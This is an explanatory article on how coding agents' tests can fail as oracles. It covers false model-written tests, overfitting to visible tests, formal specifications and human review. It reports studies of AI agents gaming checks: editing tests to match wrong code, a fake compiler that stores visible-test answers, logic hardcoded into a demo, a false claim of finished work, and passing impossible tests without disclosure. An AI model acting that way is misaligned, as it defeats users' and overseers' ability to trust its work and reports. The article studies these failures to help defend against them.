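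Those steps still bring back some of the dependence. Suppose the agents correctly expect price(100) to be 100, but the program in step 4 uses `total >= 100`. The test fails, and step 5 prompts the model to correct the test, without the option of correcting the program. If the model complies, it changes the expected output from 100, which is correct, to 90. Any test with an exact expected output that passes this step must agree with the generated program, just as tests agreed with the existing code under the pass-only rule.

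Accuracy probably rises because models make slips when they work out an output without running code. A program written from a correct reading of the description avoids many of these slips, but one written from a misreading can replace correct answers with wrong ones. The generated program is at least separate from the one the tests will check, so Nexus is close to comparing two programs written from the same description. That comparison misses any mistake the two programs share.

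The results also leave out some of the harm that false oracles could do. With GPT-4.1-mini, Nexus's tests detected 95.5% of a set of faulty HumanEval programs, compared with 60.2% for tests the model wrote directly. But these figures include only the correct tests. All 20 expected outputs were right for only 65.9% of HumanEval problems, so on the remaining third, at least one test would have rejected a correct program. When a proposed test and the generated program disagree, it would be safer to keep both answers and check that input against the specification.

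### What if the tester is wrong?

A false oracle can turn a correct program into a faulty one. Suppose a discount applies only to orders over $100, and the builder correctly writes `total > 100`. The tester misreads the rule and reports that a $100 order should have cost $90. If the builder accepts the report, it changes the condition to `total >= 100`, and all the tests pass, as they would after a real repair.

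Suppose the builder and the tester each misread the rule 10% of the time, independently, and the tester always checks $100. If the builder always obeys the tester, the final program is wrong 10% of the time, the same as with no tester, because the tester corrects a mistake in 9% of cases and introduces one in another 9%. If the agents instead take every disagreement to the shop, the program is wrong only when both misread the rule, which happens 1% of the time, but the shop has to answer a question in 18% of cases.

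Sion and April let the builder reject any complaint that contradicted the specification. No correct program became faulty in their study, even though the builders received complaints based on invalid tests. In one room-booking run, the builder left the program unchanged and pointed out that the tests had failed because they were run without their arguments. Objections like this exposed the defect in the harness. But a test that crashes is much easier to dispute than one that checks for a plausible but wrong price.

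False oracles can also delay a release. If any failing test blocked a program, the two-stage Claude tester would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs, or in 8 of 15 after the rescoring. If each test has even a 0.7% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a set of 100 tests will contain at least one wrong test about half the time.

A builder that has misread the rule will also object to a correct test, so an objection alone doesn't show whether the builder or the test is wrong. The system at HireNimbus therefore sends each failure to an arbiter, which sorts it into one of four classes. The examples here apply the classes to the discount program.

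| Class | Example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | The program gives a discount at exactly $100 | Fix the program and keep the test |
| Gap in the specification | Nobody wrote down what happens after a partial refund | Add the missing rule and try again |
| Ambiguity | "Orders over $100" could include or exclude delivery charges | Clarify the rule and restart the work |
| Noise | The test crashes because a file is missing | Repair the test or its environment |

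Sengupta and colleagues point out that rewriting the program is a waste of time if the specification allows several readings. Their scheme has no separate class for a tester that misreads a clear rule, although this is the case most likely to damage correct code. An arbiter that uses the same model as the tester might also misread the rule and classify the result as a bug. At HireNimbus, a person decides the cases that the arbiter cannot classify reliably, but an arbiter that shares the tester's misreading may not refer the case to that person.

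The builder should not be able to end a dispute by editing the test. In 30 of the 249 failed runs that Hamdi and colleagues examined, the agent changed a test, or its interpretation of the result, to fit the program. In one case, Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its own wrong output. Sion and April avoid this by withholding the test code from the builder, which receives only the input, the program's behaviour, and the requirement that the tester believes the behaviour violates. They also recommend showing the person who approves the release which tests the builder disputes, and why.

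## What happens when passing the tests is the goal?

When an agent works until its tests pass, a pass becomes weaker evidence that the program is right. This applies even to correct tests that someone else wrote, because the agent can fit the program to those tests and neglect whatever the tests don't cover. The resulting program is usually just incomplete, although agents sometimes knowingly break the specification to pass a test. Hiding the tests helps, but every result the agent sees from a hidden test reveals something about that test.

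### How a test becomes a target

A loop that ends when the tests pass selects for programs that pass them. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct, a 5% chance of being wrong but passing anyway, and an 85% chance of failing. An agent that tries once delivers a wrong program that passes the tests 5% of the time. An agent that retries until a program passes delivers a wrong one 33% of the time, because a third of passing programs are wrong. This happens even if the attempts are independent and the agent doesn't try to cheat.

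Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, using 449 issues from Python projects. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one system wrote a fix for each issue and another wrote a test from the issue's description. In 229 cases the fix passed the test at once, and 50 of those fixes (22%) failed the developers' hidden tests. In the other 220 cases, the model could revise the code or the test for up to 15 rounds. This produced 22 more passes, but 14 of them (64%) failed the hidden tests. A pass after revision was therefore much weaker evidence of a correct fix than an immediate pass. Revision may not explain the whole difference, because these were probably harder issues and some of the generated tests may have been wrong.

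Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure over many tasks, because a wrong program that passes the tests still earns the reward. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) distinguishes tests that happen to miss a fault from a model that actively searches for ways to pass without solving the task. Stronger models find more of these ways, so the paper argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves. After the team filtered out badly specified tasks and began monitoring the model's actions, the share of tasks solved through shortcuts fell from 28.6% to 0.6% across three versions of SWE-bench, and the share solved legitimately rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

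In the discount program, the agent misread the specification but was trying to follow it, so a clearer sentence would have fixed the problem. If an agent is only trying to pass the tests, a clearer sentence may change nothing, because its program has to be right only on the tested inputs.

### The gap between visible and hidden tests

One way to detect this is to keep some tests hidden and compare the pass rates:

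gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Suppose the shop introduces a $20 voucher, which comes off the total before the program checks whether the order qualifies for the discount. The agent can run four visible tests. Two check the discount without a voucher, and two check the voucher on orders too small for a discount. The agent's program passes all four, but it applies the discount first and the voucher second. Four hidden tests use the voucher on larger orders:

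| Order total before the $20 voucher | Correct price | Program's price |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 70 | 70 |
| 100 | 80 | 80 |
| 110 | 90 | 79 |
| 200 | 162 | 160 |

The program passes 100% of the visible tests and 50% of the hidden ones, so the gap is 50 percentage points. The gap doesn't show whether the agent misread the rule or ignored the order of the two steps because no visible test depended on it. A small gap doesn't necessarily mean the program works, since a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

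### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to 30 systems-programming tasks. They range in size from a JSON parser, with a reference implementation of about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. The hidden tests add no new requirements, and each reference implementation passes both sets.

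The researchers ran Codex, Claude Code and an open-source agent called OpenCode about 2,000 times, with models such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests differed widely. Models that did better on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores, but even the strongest had some gap.

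Larger programs had larger gaps. The worst gap was 21 points for reference implementations under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. The 90th percentile, the level that nine runs in ten stay below, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, though the relationship is loose (R² = 0.21). The 27-point figure describes the worst runs rather than typical ones. On the much smaller services that Sion and April used, the builder's final programs had no gap.

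More work did not reliably close the gap. It widened in the researchers' appendix, which covers an earlier study of agents that speed up code for graphics processors. The share of tasks with a better visible score exceeded the share with a real improvement by 26 percentage points after 10 steps and by 58 points after 100 steps.

Broader visible tests had mixed effects. When the researchers added visible tests of combined features, the gap for one database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for a C compiler rose by 25. (That database has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth 9 points.)

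### Incomplete programs and deliberate gaming

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues describe the whole gap as *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward without achieving what the reward was meant to encourage. This seems too broad, because an agent that honestly tries to build a database but handles combined features badly will also produce a gap. The researchers' own inspection of a selection of the programs supports a narrower use of the term. They sorted these programs into genuine solutions, programs whose features worked only in isolation, programs that missed edge cases, and deliberate exploits, which were rare.

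The researchers judged the programs by how the agents had built them. One database had separate code for each kind of query but no shared record of the tables and columns in use. It passed every visible test and 35% of the hidden ones. Each part was a real attempt at the feature, so the researchers did not consider the failures deliberate. One supposed C compiler only stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of them and none of the hidden ones, and nobody honestly trying to write a compiler would produce such a program. Less extreme cases are harder to classify, because the code doesn't show why an agent left something out.

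The same run had earlier produced a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run selected the fake one because its visible score was higher. Even if agents rarely cheat, a process that generates many programs and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to select one that cheats.

A gap between visible and hidden test scores can also appear when nobody games the tests. SpecBench evaluated a C compiler written by Claude Opus 4.6 under human supervision. Claude had used a standard collection of more than 900 C programs to test the compiler during development. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. The standard collection checks only that valid programs work.

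### The library behind the demo

An agent can pass every hidden test without building what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild an interactive data table as a library that other programs could use. The existing table, written for a different web framework, served as the specification, so there was no ambiguous description to misread. The researchers had 222 tests of the table's behaviour. These tests need an interface to click on, so they run on a small demo application, which should get its behaviour from the library.

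Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each did nine of the 18 runs. In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other 12, they could run the tests and see each one's name and result, but not its code. The researchers then audited four features, including sorting and column resizing, to see whether the demo used the library's code for them. Where the library's code looked unused, they disabled it and reran the tests. These still passed, which confirmed that the demo did not depend on that code.

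| | No access to the tests | Could run the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 6 | 12 |
| Tests passed, out of 222 | 148 to 189 | 221 or 222, except for one run with 161 |
| Runs with unused or missing library code for at least one feature | 0 | 7 |

Without test results, the agents built real but incomplete libraries. When they had the results, they got the behaviour almost perfect, but often by writing it directly into the demo. One agent produced no library but still reported that the work was done. The run that scored 161 built a real library without ever using the tests.

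GPT-5.5 left library code unused or missing in all five runs where it used the tests, even when its instructions described them as a development aid and not the goal. Claude did so in two of six runs, both with looser instructions. In its other four runs, Claude passed all 222 tests with a demo that used the library, so access to test results does not make this failure inevitable. But Claude wrote no test files of its own in the six runs with access, compared with 10 or 11 in each run without it.

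Ma and colleagues do not call this reward hacking, because a correct library would pass all the tests and the tested behaviour worked. The tests could not detect where the code was. One agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests it knew it was doing less than the user had asked. Others described libraries they had not built, possibly because they were confused. The study covered only one task and two models, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

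### When a test contradicts the specification

A more direct way to measure gaming is to make honest success impossible. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the specification, and told the models to follow the specification. A program could pass the tests only by violating the specification.

In 2025, several leading models did this on around half or more of one set of SWE-bench tasks, but usually much less often on the shorter LiveCodeBench problems. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) later excluded 16% to 19% of the SWE-bench tasks because the altered test files were broken, so the 2025 SWE-bench rates are approximate.

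Newer figures cover only the LiveCodeBench problems. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed about a fifth of the impossible tasks, while Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 passed fewer than 3%. Adding one sentence to the prompt, such as a notice that a person would review the work, cut Sonnet's passes on the same 60 tasks from 22 to between 1 and 8 without reducing its success on the unaltered tasks.

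Asking for a final report takes very little effort, and when Ghosh did so, the models disclosed what they had done in all 55 cases. In the 52 cases involving Sonnet or Opus, neither had mentioned it before being asked. Unlike an agent that has misread the specification, these agents evidently knew that their programs did not follow it.

### What optimisation does to other checks

An agent can raise a mutation score by writing tests that record its program's current outputs, right or wrong. If it also writes the mutants, it can make them easy to kill. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) used mutants in a training reward but did not let the model judge correctness. A mutant counted only if the benchmark's real tests rejected it, and the model lost points if its own test accepted a faulty fix or rejected a correct one. After training, 41.7% of the fixes that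 the model's tests accepted were correct, up from 26.8%, but most were still wrong.

Agreement is even easier to increase without improving correctness, since two copies of the same wrong program always agree. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a model rewarded for giving the same answer as most of its other attempts. Eventually agreement rose sharply while accuracy on held-out questions collapsed. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small model trained this way answered "0" to two unrelated science problems, although its working contained the right answers. A reward for programs with matching outputs would have the same weakness, though these experiments did not use programs.

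Weaker properties are easier to satisfy. For example, almost any pricing program satisfies "the price is never negative". *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists weak or empty specifications as a recurring problem when models write both a program and the statement to prove about it. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for empty specifications, because an empty specification that passes the checker could otherwise score higher than a meaningful one that fails.

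Ordinary tests have the same problem if one model earns rewards for both its code and its tests. The model can write trivial tests that its own code will pass, which Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call "self-collusion" in *Code-A1*. They instead train two models, rewarding one for passing tests and the other for exposing faults. The second model might also learn to reject correct programs, so the researchers run each test input on a known correct solution and replace any wrong expected output. Even with separate models, the method therefore still needs a source of correct answers.

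### Protecting and hiding the tests

The simplest protection is to stop the agent from editing the tests. Anthropic recommends that the agent start a bug fix by writing a test that reproduces the bug. The user checks that the test fails for the expected reason, saves it, and blocks changes to test files while the agent works on the fix. A later pass is weaker evidence than the proof Anthropic describes, because the locked test may be wrong, in which case the agent can pass it only by breaking the program.

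An agent therefore needs a way to report that a locked test is wrong. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and report a faulty test, the share of impossible SWE-bench tasks that GPT-5 passed fell from about half to about a tenth, though Claude Opus 4.1's results changed much less. Making tests read-only helped mainly with models that tended to edit them, and it does not prevent an agent from fitting its program to a test it can read.

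Hiding the tests reduced the rate almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. This may be because tests often contain details that the written task leaves out. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) also hides the results from the agent, which works through 20 requests for changes to the same program while a separate grader runs hidden tests. This is a good way to measure unattended work, but it gives the agent no chance to fix the problems that the tests find.

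Ahmed and colleagues tried a compromise between showing the model everything and showing it nothing by telling it only whether its fix had passed the generated test. Eight of the 14 revisions that then passed still failed the developers' tests. That is not clearly better than the 14 out of 22 that failed when the model could read the test.

Another option is to give the agent only *counterexamples*, individual cases that expose a weakness. Mohsin and colleagues showed their model the mutants that its tests had missed, but never the real tests or their verdicts. In the voucher example, a tester could report that a $110 order should have cost $90. The agent might swap the two steps, or it might make a change that fixes only the $110 order. The tester needs a fresh case, such as the $200 order, to tell which it did.

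Feedback of any kind can only reveal faults that some test exposes. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test failed hidden ones, depending on the method. In one group, all 55 programs passed the visible tests on the first attempt, so the agent revised nothing, but five failed hidden tests.

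### How repeated feedback reveals hidden tests

The agents in *Building to the Test* never saw the tests' code, but they could run the tests repeatedly, and one ran them 114 times. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies a similar problem in machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit predictions and see their score on hidden data. A contestant who keeps every change that raises the score will keep some that helped only by luck. With ordinary scoring, the error in the reported score can grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

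The amount of information in each reply matters a great deal. Suppose each program an agent writes is wrong on 5% of inputs, and the hidden suite has 100 randomly chosen tests. The probability that a program passes them all is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the agent learns only whether the whole suite passed, and stops at the first pass, the chance that any of k programs passes is at most k × 0.6%, which is about 1.8% for three attempts and 30% for fifty.

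If the agent also learns how many tests passed, it can use that number to choose its next program. A failing score can be anything from 0 to 99, so there could be 100 different second programs and 10,000 different third ones. Blum and Hardt count possible submissions in a similar way in their proof. With 10,101 possible programs across three attempts, the upper limit on the chance of a wrong one passing is far above 100%, so the limit guarantees nothing. A list of the tests that failed gives the agent even more information.

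Blum and Hardt propose releasing a new score only when it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeating the old score. The possible error then grows much more slowly with the number of submissions. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that still causes severe overfitting when the hidden sample is small. Hidden test suites for software are often small; SpecBench averages 93 tests per task. People also usually choose software tests by hand rather than at random, so these guarantees apply only loosely.

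A safer approach is to split the hidden tests, using one part for feedback and the other for a single final check. The competition site Kaggle similarly uses one hidden set for the public scores and another for the final ranking. If a program fails the final check and the agent uses the result to revise it, the next final check needs new tests.

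## Which checks can come from outside the agent?

The most useful outside check on a misreading is usually a person's answer to a well-chosen question. In the discount example, someone at the shop only has to say that a $100 order costs $100. Compilers, crash detectors and published test suites need less human effort, but they don't contain the shop's pricing rule. A machine-checked proof covers every input, but it shows only that the program matches a formal specification, which the agent may also have written. Real use can expose almost any mistake, but often only after it has done some harm.

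The table applies each check to the agent's faulty program, which takes 10% off orders from $100 upwards.

| Check | What it can decide | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler or crash detector | The program runs and returns a number | Almost nothing | Wrong prices |
| Published conformance suite | Nothing here, because no standard covers this shop's discount | Little, if a suite exists | Rules particular to one customer |
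| Example approved by the shop | An order of $100 should cost $100 | A little of someone's attention | Inputs nobody asks about |
| Machine-checked proof | The program matches its formal specification at every total | Writing the specification and the proof | Mistakes in the specification |
| Real use | Whether the shop and its customers accept the prices | Harm before anyone notices | Mistakes nobody notices or reports |

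### Compilers, crash detectors and conformance suites

A compiler for a typed language rejects a program that uses the wrong kind of data, such as text where a number belongs. Some languages let programmers put many more rules into the types. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* gives the example of a function that multiplies two matrices. Its type can require the first matrix to have as many columns as the second has rows, and code that breaks this rule won't compile. The shop could similarly require every price to be at least zero and no more than the order total. That would catch some mistakes, but code with either `total >= 100` or `total > 100` would still compile.

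Crash detectors have a similar limit. They would have missed most of the bugs that Naziri and colleagues reported, and the discount program never crashes.

A *conformance suite* is a set of tests that a standards body or a project publishes so that anyone can check a new implementation of a standard. The Unicode Consortium, for example, publishes test data for its rules on processing text. The agent did not choose the suite's expected outputs, so if it misreads the standard, its code will probably fail some of the tests. Using the suite takes little work because someone else has written it. But a suite can leave out whole areas, as the C collection that Claude used for its compiler left out invalid programs. Much of what people ask agents to build also has no published standard.

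### Asking about the right input

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right, so a tool should get as much information as possible from each question. In the discount example, the tool should ask about $100, where the two readings differ.

A tool called TiCoder finds such questions automatically. As Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe it, the process is:

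1. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests from the same request.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
3. It picks the test that splits the candidates most evenly and asks the user whether that test is right.
4. The user answers yes, no or "undefined". After a yes or a no, TiCoder discards the candidates that contradict the answer.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 up to a set limit, then returns the remaining programs and the approved tests.

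TiCoder scores each test as min(a, b) / max(a, b), where a is the number of candidate programs that pass and b is the number that fail. An even split scores 1, and a test on which all the candidates agree scores 0. Suppose three of five candidates use `total >= 100` and two use `total > 100`. Tests at $50 and $200 score 0. A test that expects price(100) to be 90 scores 2/3, so TiCoder asks the shop whether that test is correct. The shop answers no, which eliminates the three programs that use `total >= 100`. If every question split the remaining readings in half, five questions could distinguish 32.

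This fails if all the candidates share the misreading. When all five use `total >= 100`, every test scores 0, so the scores don't lead TiCoder to ask about $100. One remedy is to have the model first list the possible readings, including those it considers unlikely, and write a program for each. The programs would then give different results at $100 even if the model strongly favored the wrong reading. The short skill that did best in the Zstd experiment contained similar advice.

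### Experiments with approved tests

The first TiCoder paper, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), simulated the user. The first test TiCoder proposed was correct for 61% of MBPP problems and 73% of HumanEval problems. Within ten questions, it had proposed a correct test for 87% and 96% of them, respectively.

Fakhoury and colleagues then ran a study with 15 programmers, more than half from universities. Each did three short tasks, each with a different assistant. The first assistant showed five suggested programs, at most one of which was correct. With the second, participants approved or rejected two tests, and the assistant removed the programs that contradicted their answers. With the third, they gave the expected outputs instead. Participants then had to say which program, if any, was correct.

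| | No questions | Approve or reject tests | Supply the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental workload (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the improvement to 64% was not, and neither were the differences in time. Participants who answered the questions correctly had only three or four programs left to compare, which made the final choice easier. The tool is meant to help in this way, but as a result the study doesn't show that people became better at reading code.

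People also gave wrong answers. One task was to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that is missing from a sorted list. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with 0 as the expected output approved it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues note that participants might not have spotted the mistake if the proposed test had listed 3 as the output. A single wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so users need a way to skip a question.

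In a larger simulation with four models, TiCoder raised the share of problems solved by its top suggestion by about 46 percentage points within five questions. The simulated user looked up every answer in a reference solution and never made a mistake, so real users would probably gain less.

More recent work has moved from single functions to whole projects. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that asks the programmer yes-or-no questions about a planned feature. For a website that manages conference papers, it might ask whether to hide reviewers' names from authors. Aporia saves each answer and turns it into a group of tests. Fourteen programmers tried both Aporia and an ordinary planning agent, and they understood the finished code more accurately with Aporia. An agent still writes the tests and could misread an answer, so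 Aporia adds a short summary of each test's input and output for the programmer to check.

Current models still misunderstand some requirements after asking about them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) based the 100 tasks in *SWE-Clar* on freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. An agent could question a simulated client only before starting work. It then built the software and, in a separate run, answered questions about the requirements. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, scoring 87.5% on the questions and passing every acceptance test on 67 tasks. Models that understood the requirements better also tended to build better software (a correlation of 0.89). The simulated client answered from a complete list of requirements, which most real clients don't have.

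Models are also poor at judging when to ask. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) gave models clear requirements and ambiguous versions of the same ones. Only about half of the requirements the models called ambiguous were ambiguous, and a model could match that by flagging everything if the two kinds were equally common. Running several programs and asking a person only where their outputs differ seems a better use of that person's time, because each question concerns a real difference in behaviour. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, suggests keeping the answers with the tests and calls for comparing targeted questions with having people approve every test.

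### Proof moves the problem to the specification

A *formal specification* states what a program must do in a language precise enough for a computer to check. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, `requires` introduces a condition on the inputs and `ensures` introduces a condition on the result. The verifier tries to prove that the program meets the second whenever the first holds. The discount agent might write:

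```
method Price(total: int) returns (p: real)
  requires total >= 0
  ensures total >= 100 ==> p == total as real * 0.9
  ensures total < 100 ==> p == total as real
```

The faulty program satisfies this specification for every total, so the proof succeeds, but it is useless to the shop because the specification also starts the discount at $100. In the earlier notation, the proof shows that P(x) = S'(x) for every total, not just the tested ones. Like a test run, it doesn't compare S' with S, so the oracle problem now applies to the specification instead of the code.

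A specification can also leave out a requirement. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. As with a property-based test for sorting, the specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. This condition is easy to forget. The sample test in *The Specification Spectrum* omits it and would therefore accept the empty list too.

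Experts can miss the same kind of gap. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists share. It required everything in the result to be in both lists, but didn't require the result to include every shared element. An empty result therefore always satisfied the specification, yet expert reviewers had labelled it "strong".

### How often are model-written specifications wrong?

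In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, using Verus, a proof tool for Rust. The researchers converted each specification into a program and ran it on valid and invalid inputs, and on correct and incorrect outputs. For instance, if the task was to find the first 20 in a list, the specification had to reject the position of the second 20. Many of the test cases were "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. The hacks exposed errors that the official tests missed.

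Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% of the specifications right, GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%. Three open models got between 21.5% and 25.5% right, although many of their specifications failed because of syntax errors. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

Writing a correct program seems to be easier than specifying one. In the study, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote correct Python programs for 153 of 187 problems that it had specified wrongly. It was also an unreliable judge of its own specifications, approving 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

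Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, looked for specifications that are too weak. They call a specification *strong* if it allows exactly one output for each valid input, and *weak* if it allows more than one for some input. If Q(x, y) means that the specification accepts output y for input x, a proof of strength has to show that

Q(x, y₁) and Q(x, y₂) together imply y₁ = y₂

for every valid x. The proof also relies on a program that meets the specification, which shows that at least one output is allowed. To prove weakness, the tool mutates the program, looks for a mutant that still passes verification, and then finds an input on which the two programs give different outputs.

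One method in the data calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its specification required only that the answer be at least zero. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returned 462. A mutant that always returned 0 also passed verification.

Of 218 verified methods that GPT-4 and PaLM-2 had helped to write, 51 (23%) had weak specifications, including 19 that human reviewers had labelled strong. In a second benchmark, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak, counting only files with a single method. (The benchmark's creators had also asked a model for deliberately weak specifications, so the overall share of weak ones there says little about how often models make this mistake.)

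A strong specification can still be wrong. The agent's discount specification is strong because it allows exactly one price for every total, but its price at $100 is incorrect. Similarly, tests can get a perfect mutation score even if they expect wrong results. Some good specifications are also deliberately weak, for example when a route planner may return any of several equally short routes.

Amster and colleagues use two models to compare a specification with the original request. The first translates the specification into plain English without seeing the request, and the second compares the translation with the request. On Dafny specifications, some with deliberate mistakes, this method's accuracy was 93%, the average of its accuracy on correct specifications and on faulty ones. A single model that saw both texts scored 84%, or 89% when it was given a list of harmless ways to rewrite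 a specification. The advantage shrank as the judging model got stronger. A judge that takes "over $100" to mean "at least $100" could still approve the faulty specification, but the shop can also read the translation itself.

Concrete examples can check a specification too. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced specifications and proofs for 98.2% of 110 Dafny programs. The study included test cases with known outputs, and these exposed every specification defect the researchers found. If the test cases include the shop's own example, price(100) = 100, verification fails because the example contradicts the agent's specification.

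People also write weak specifications, even for important systems. Silva and colleagues describe how earlier researchers examined IronFleet, a verified system for coordinating computers. Its specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once, so the program still passed verification after the earlier researchers disabled the code that removed duplicate requests.

Proof is most worthwhile for a small, critical component whose specification people can read and check, because it then rules out mistakes on inputs that no tester would have tried. *The Specification Spectrum* warns that a complete specification for an ordinary application is often longer and harder to write than the program. Verified code also has to work with unverified software, such as databases. An agent can also prove something that hardly matters, as the vacuous proofs in the Zstd experiment showed.

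### How reliable are human-written tests?

Tests that people wrote are independent of the agent, but many are unsuitable for checking its work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited problems, even though three experts had approved every problem when OpenAI created the benchmark.

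In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test for the code-checking tool pylint imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. In one example from SymPy, the developers had fixed three problems in one change, and the tests covered all three even though the task described only one.

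The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model kept failing, where false oracles are likely to be more common. Nobody audited the rest of the benchmark, and the faulty problems found are about 16% of the whole. Yu and colleagues had already found the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong patches, in other Verified tasks.

Published tests lose some of their independence once models have trained on them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that auditors considered almost impossible. For one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't in the task description, and the model recalled the name from the project's release notes.

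OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after an audit found that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken too. The paper explains that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may be too strict to serve as oracles for other solutions.

A project may reject code even if it passes good tests. In August 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gave 18 real tasks from two open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to METR's *Research Update*, 38% of the agent's attempts passed the tests that the projects' developers had written. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests, including four that had passed the tests, and found that none was ready to merge. One of those four had a fault in its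 main function, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a pull request that had passed.

A larger follow-up used the projects' own maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by five models without being told who had written them. The maintainers were inconsistent, accepting only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged. After an adjustment for this, they would have rejected roughly half of the models' pull requests that passed the tests. Some rejections were for faulty behaviour and others for poor style. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, so the study doesn't show whether they could have fixed these problems.

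### What real use can reveal

Real use tests the program against what people need, so it can show that the specification was wrong, but only if someone notices the error. A customer who pays $90 for a $100 order has no reason to complain, so the shop may lose $10 on each such order until someone checks the accounts. Charging full price to customers who were due a discount would bring complaints much sooner.

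Rare inputs also take time to appear. If the shop has 100 orders a day and one in 500 totals exactly $100, the wrong price comes up about once every five days. Companies often release a change to a few customers first, which limits the harm but also provides less evidence of errors. If the shop released the change to 1% of its customers, it would wait about 500 days on average for the first wrong price.

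A program can check its own results while customers use it. Lahiri describes such runtime checks, which test a condition on every run and report any violation. They use real inputs that no tester had to think of, but a person or the agent still has to supply the condition. If the condition came from the agent's reading, the $90 price would pass every time.

More faults may be reaching users. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, cites March 2026 figures from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams. Across 22,000 developers, incidents per pull request more than tripled as teams went from low to high use of AI. The figures don't show that AI caused the increase, or how many incidents came from misread requirements.

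When a complaint or an accounting error exposes a mistake, the shop can record the correct result as an approved example. Then, when the agent's test still expects the wrong result and fails on the repaired program, whoever sees the failure will know to change the test rather than the program.
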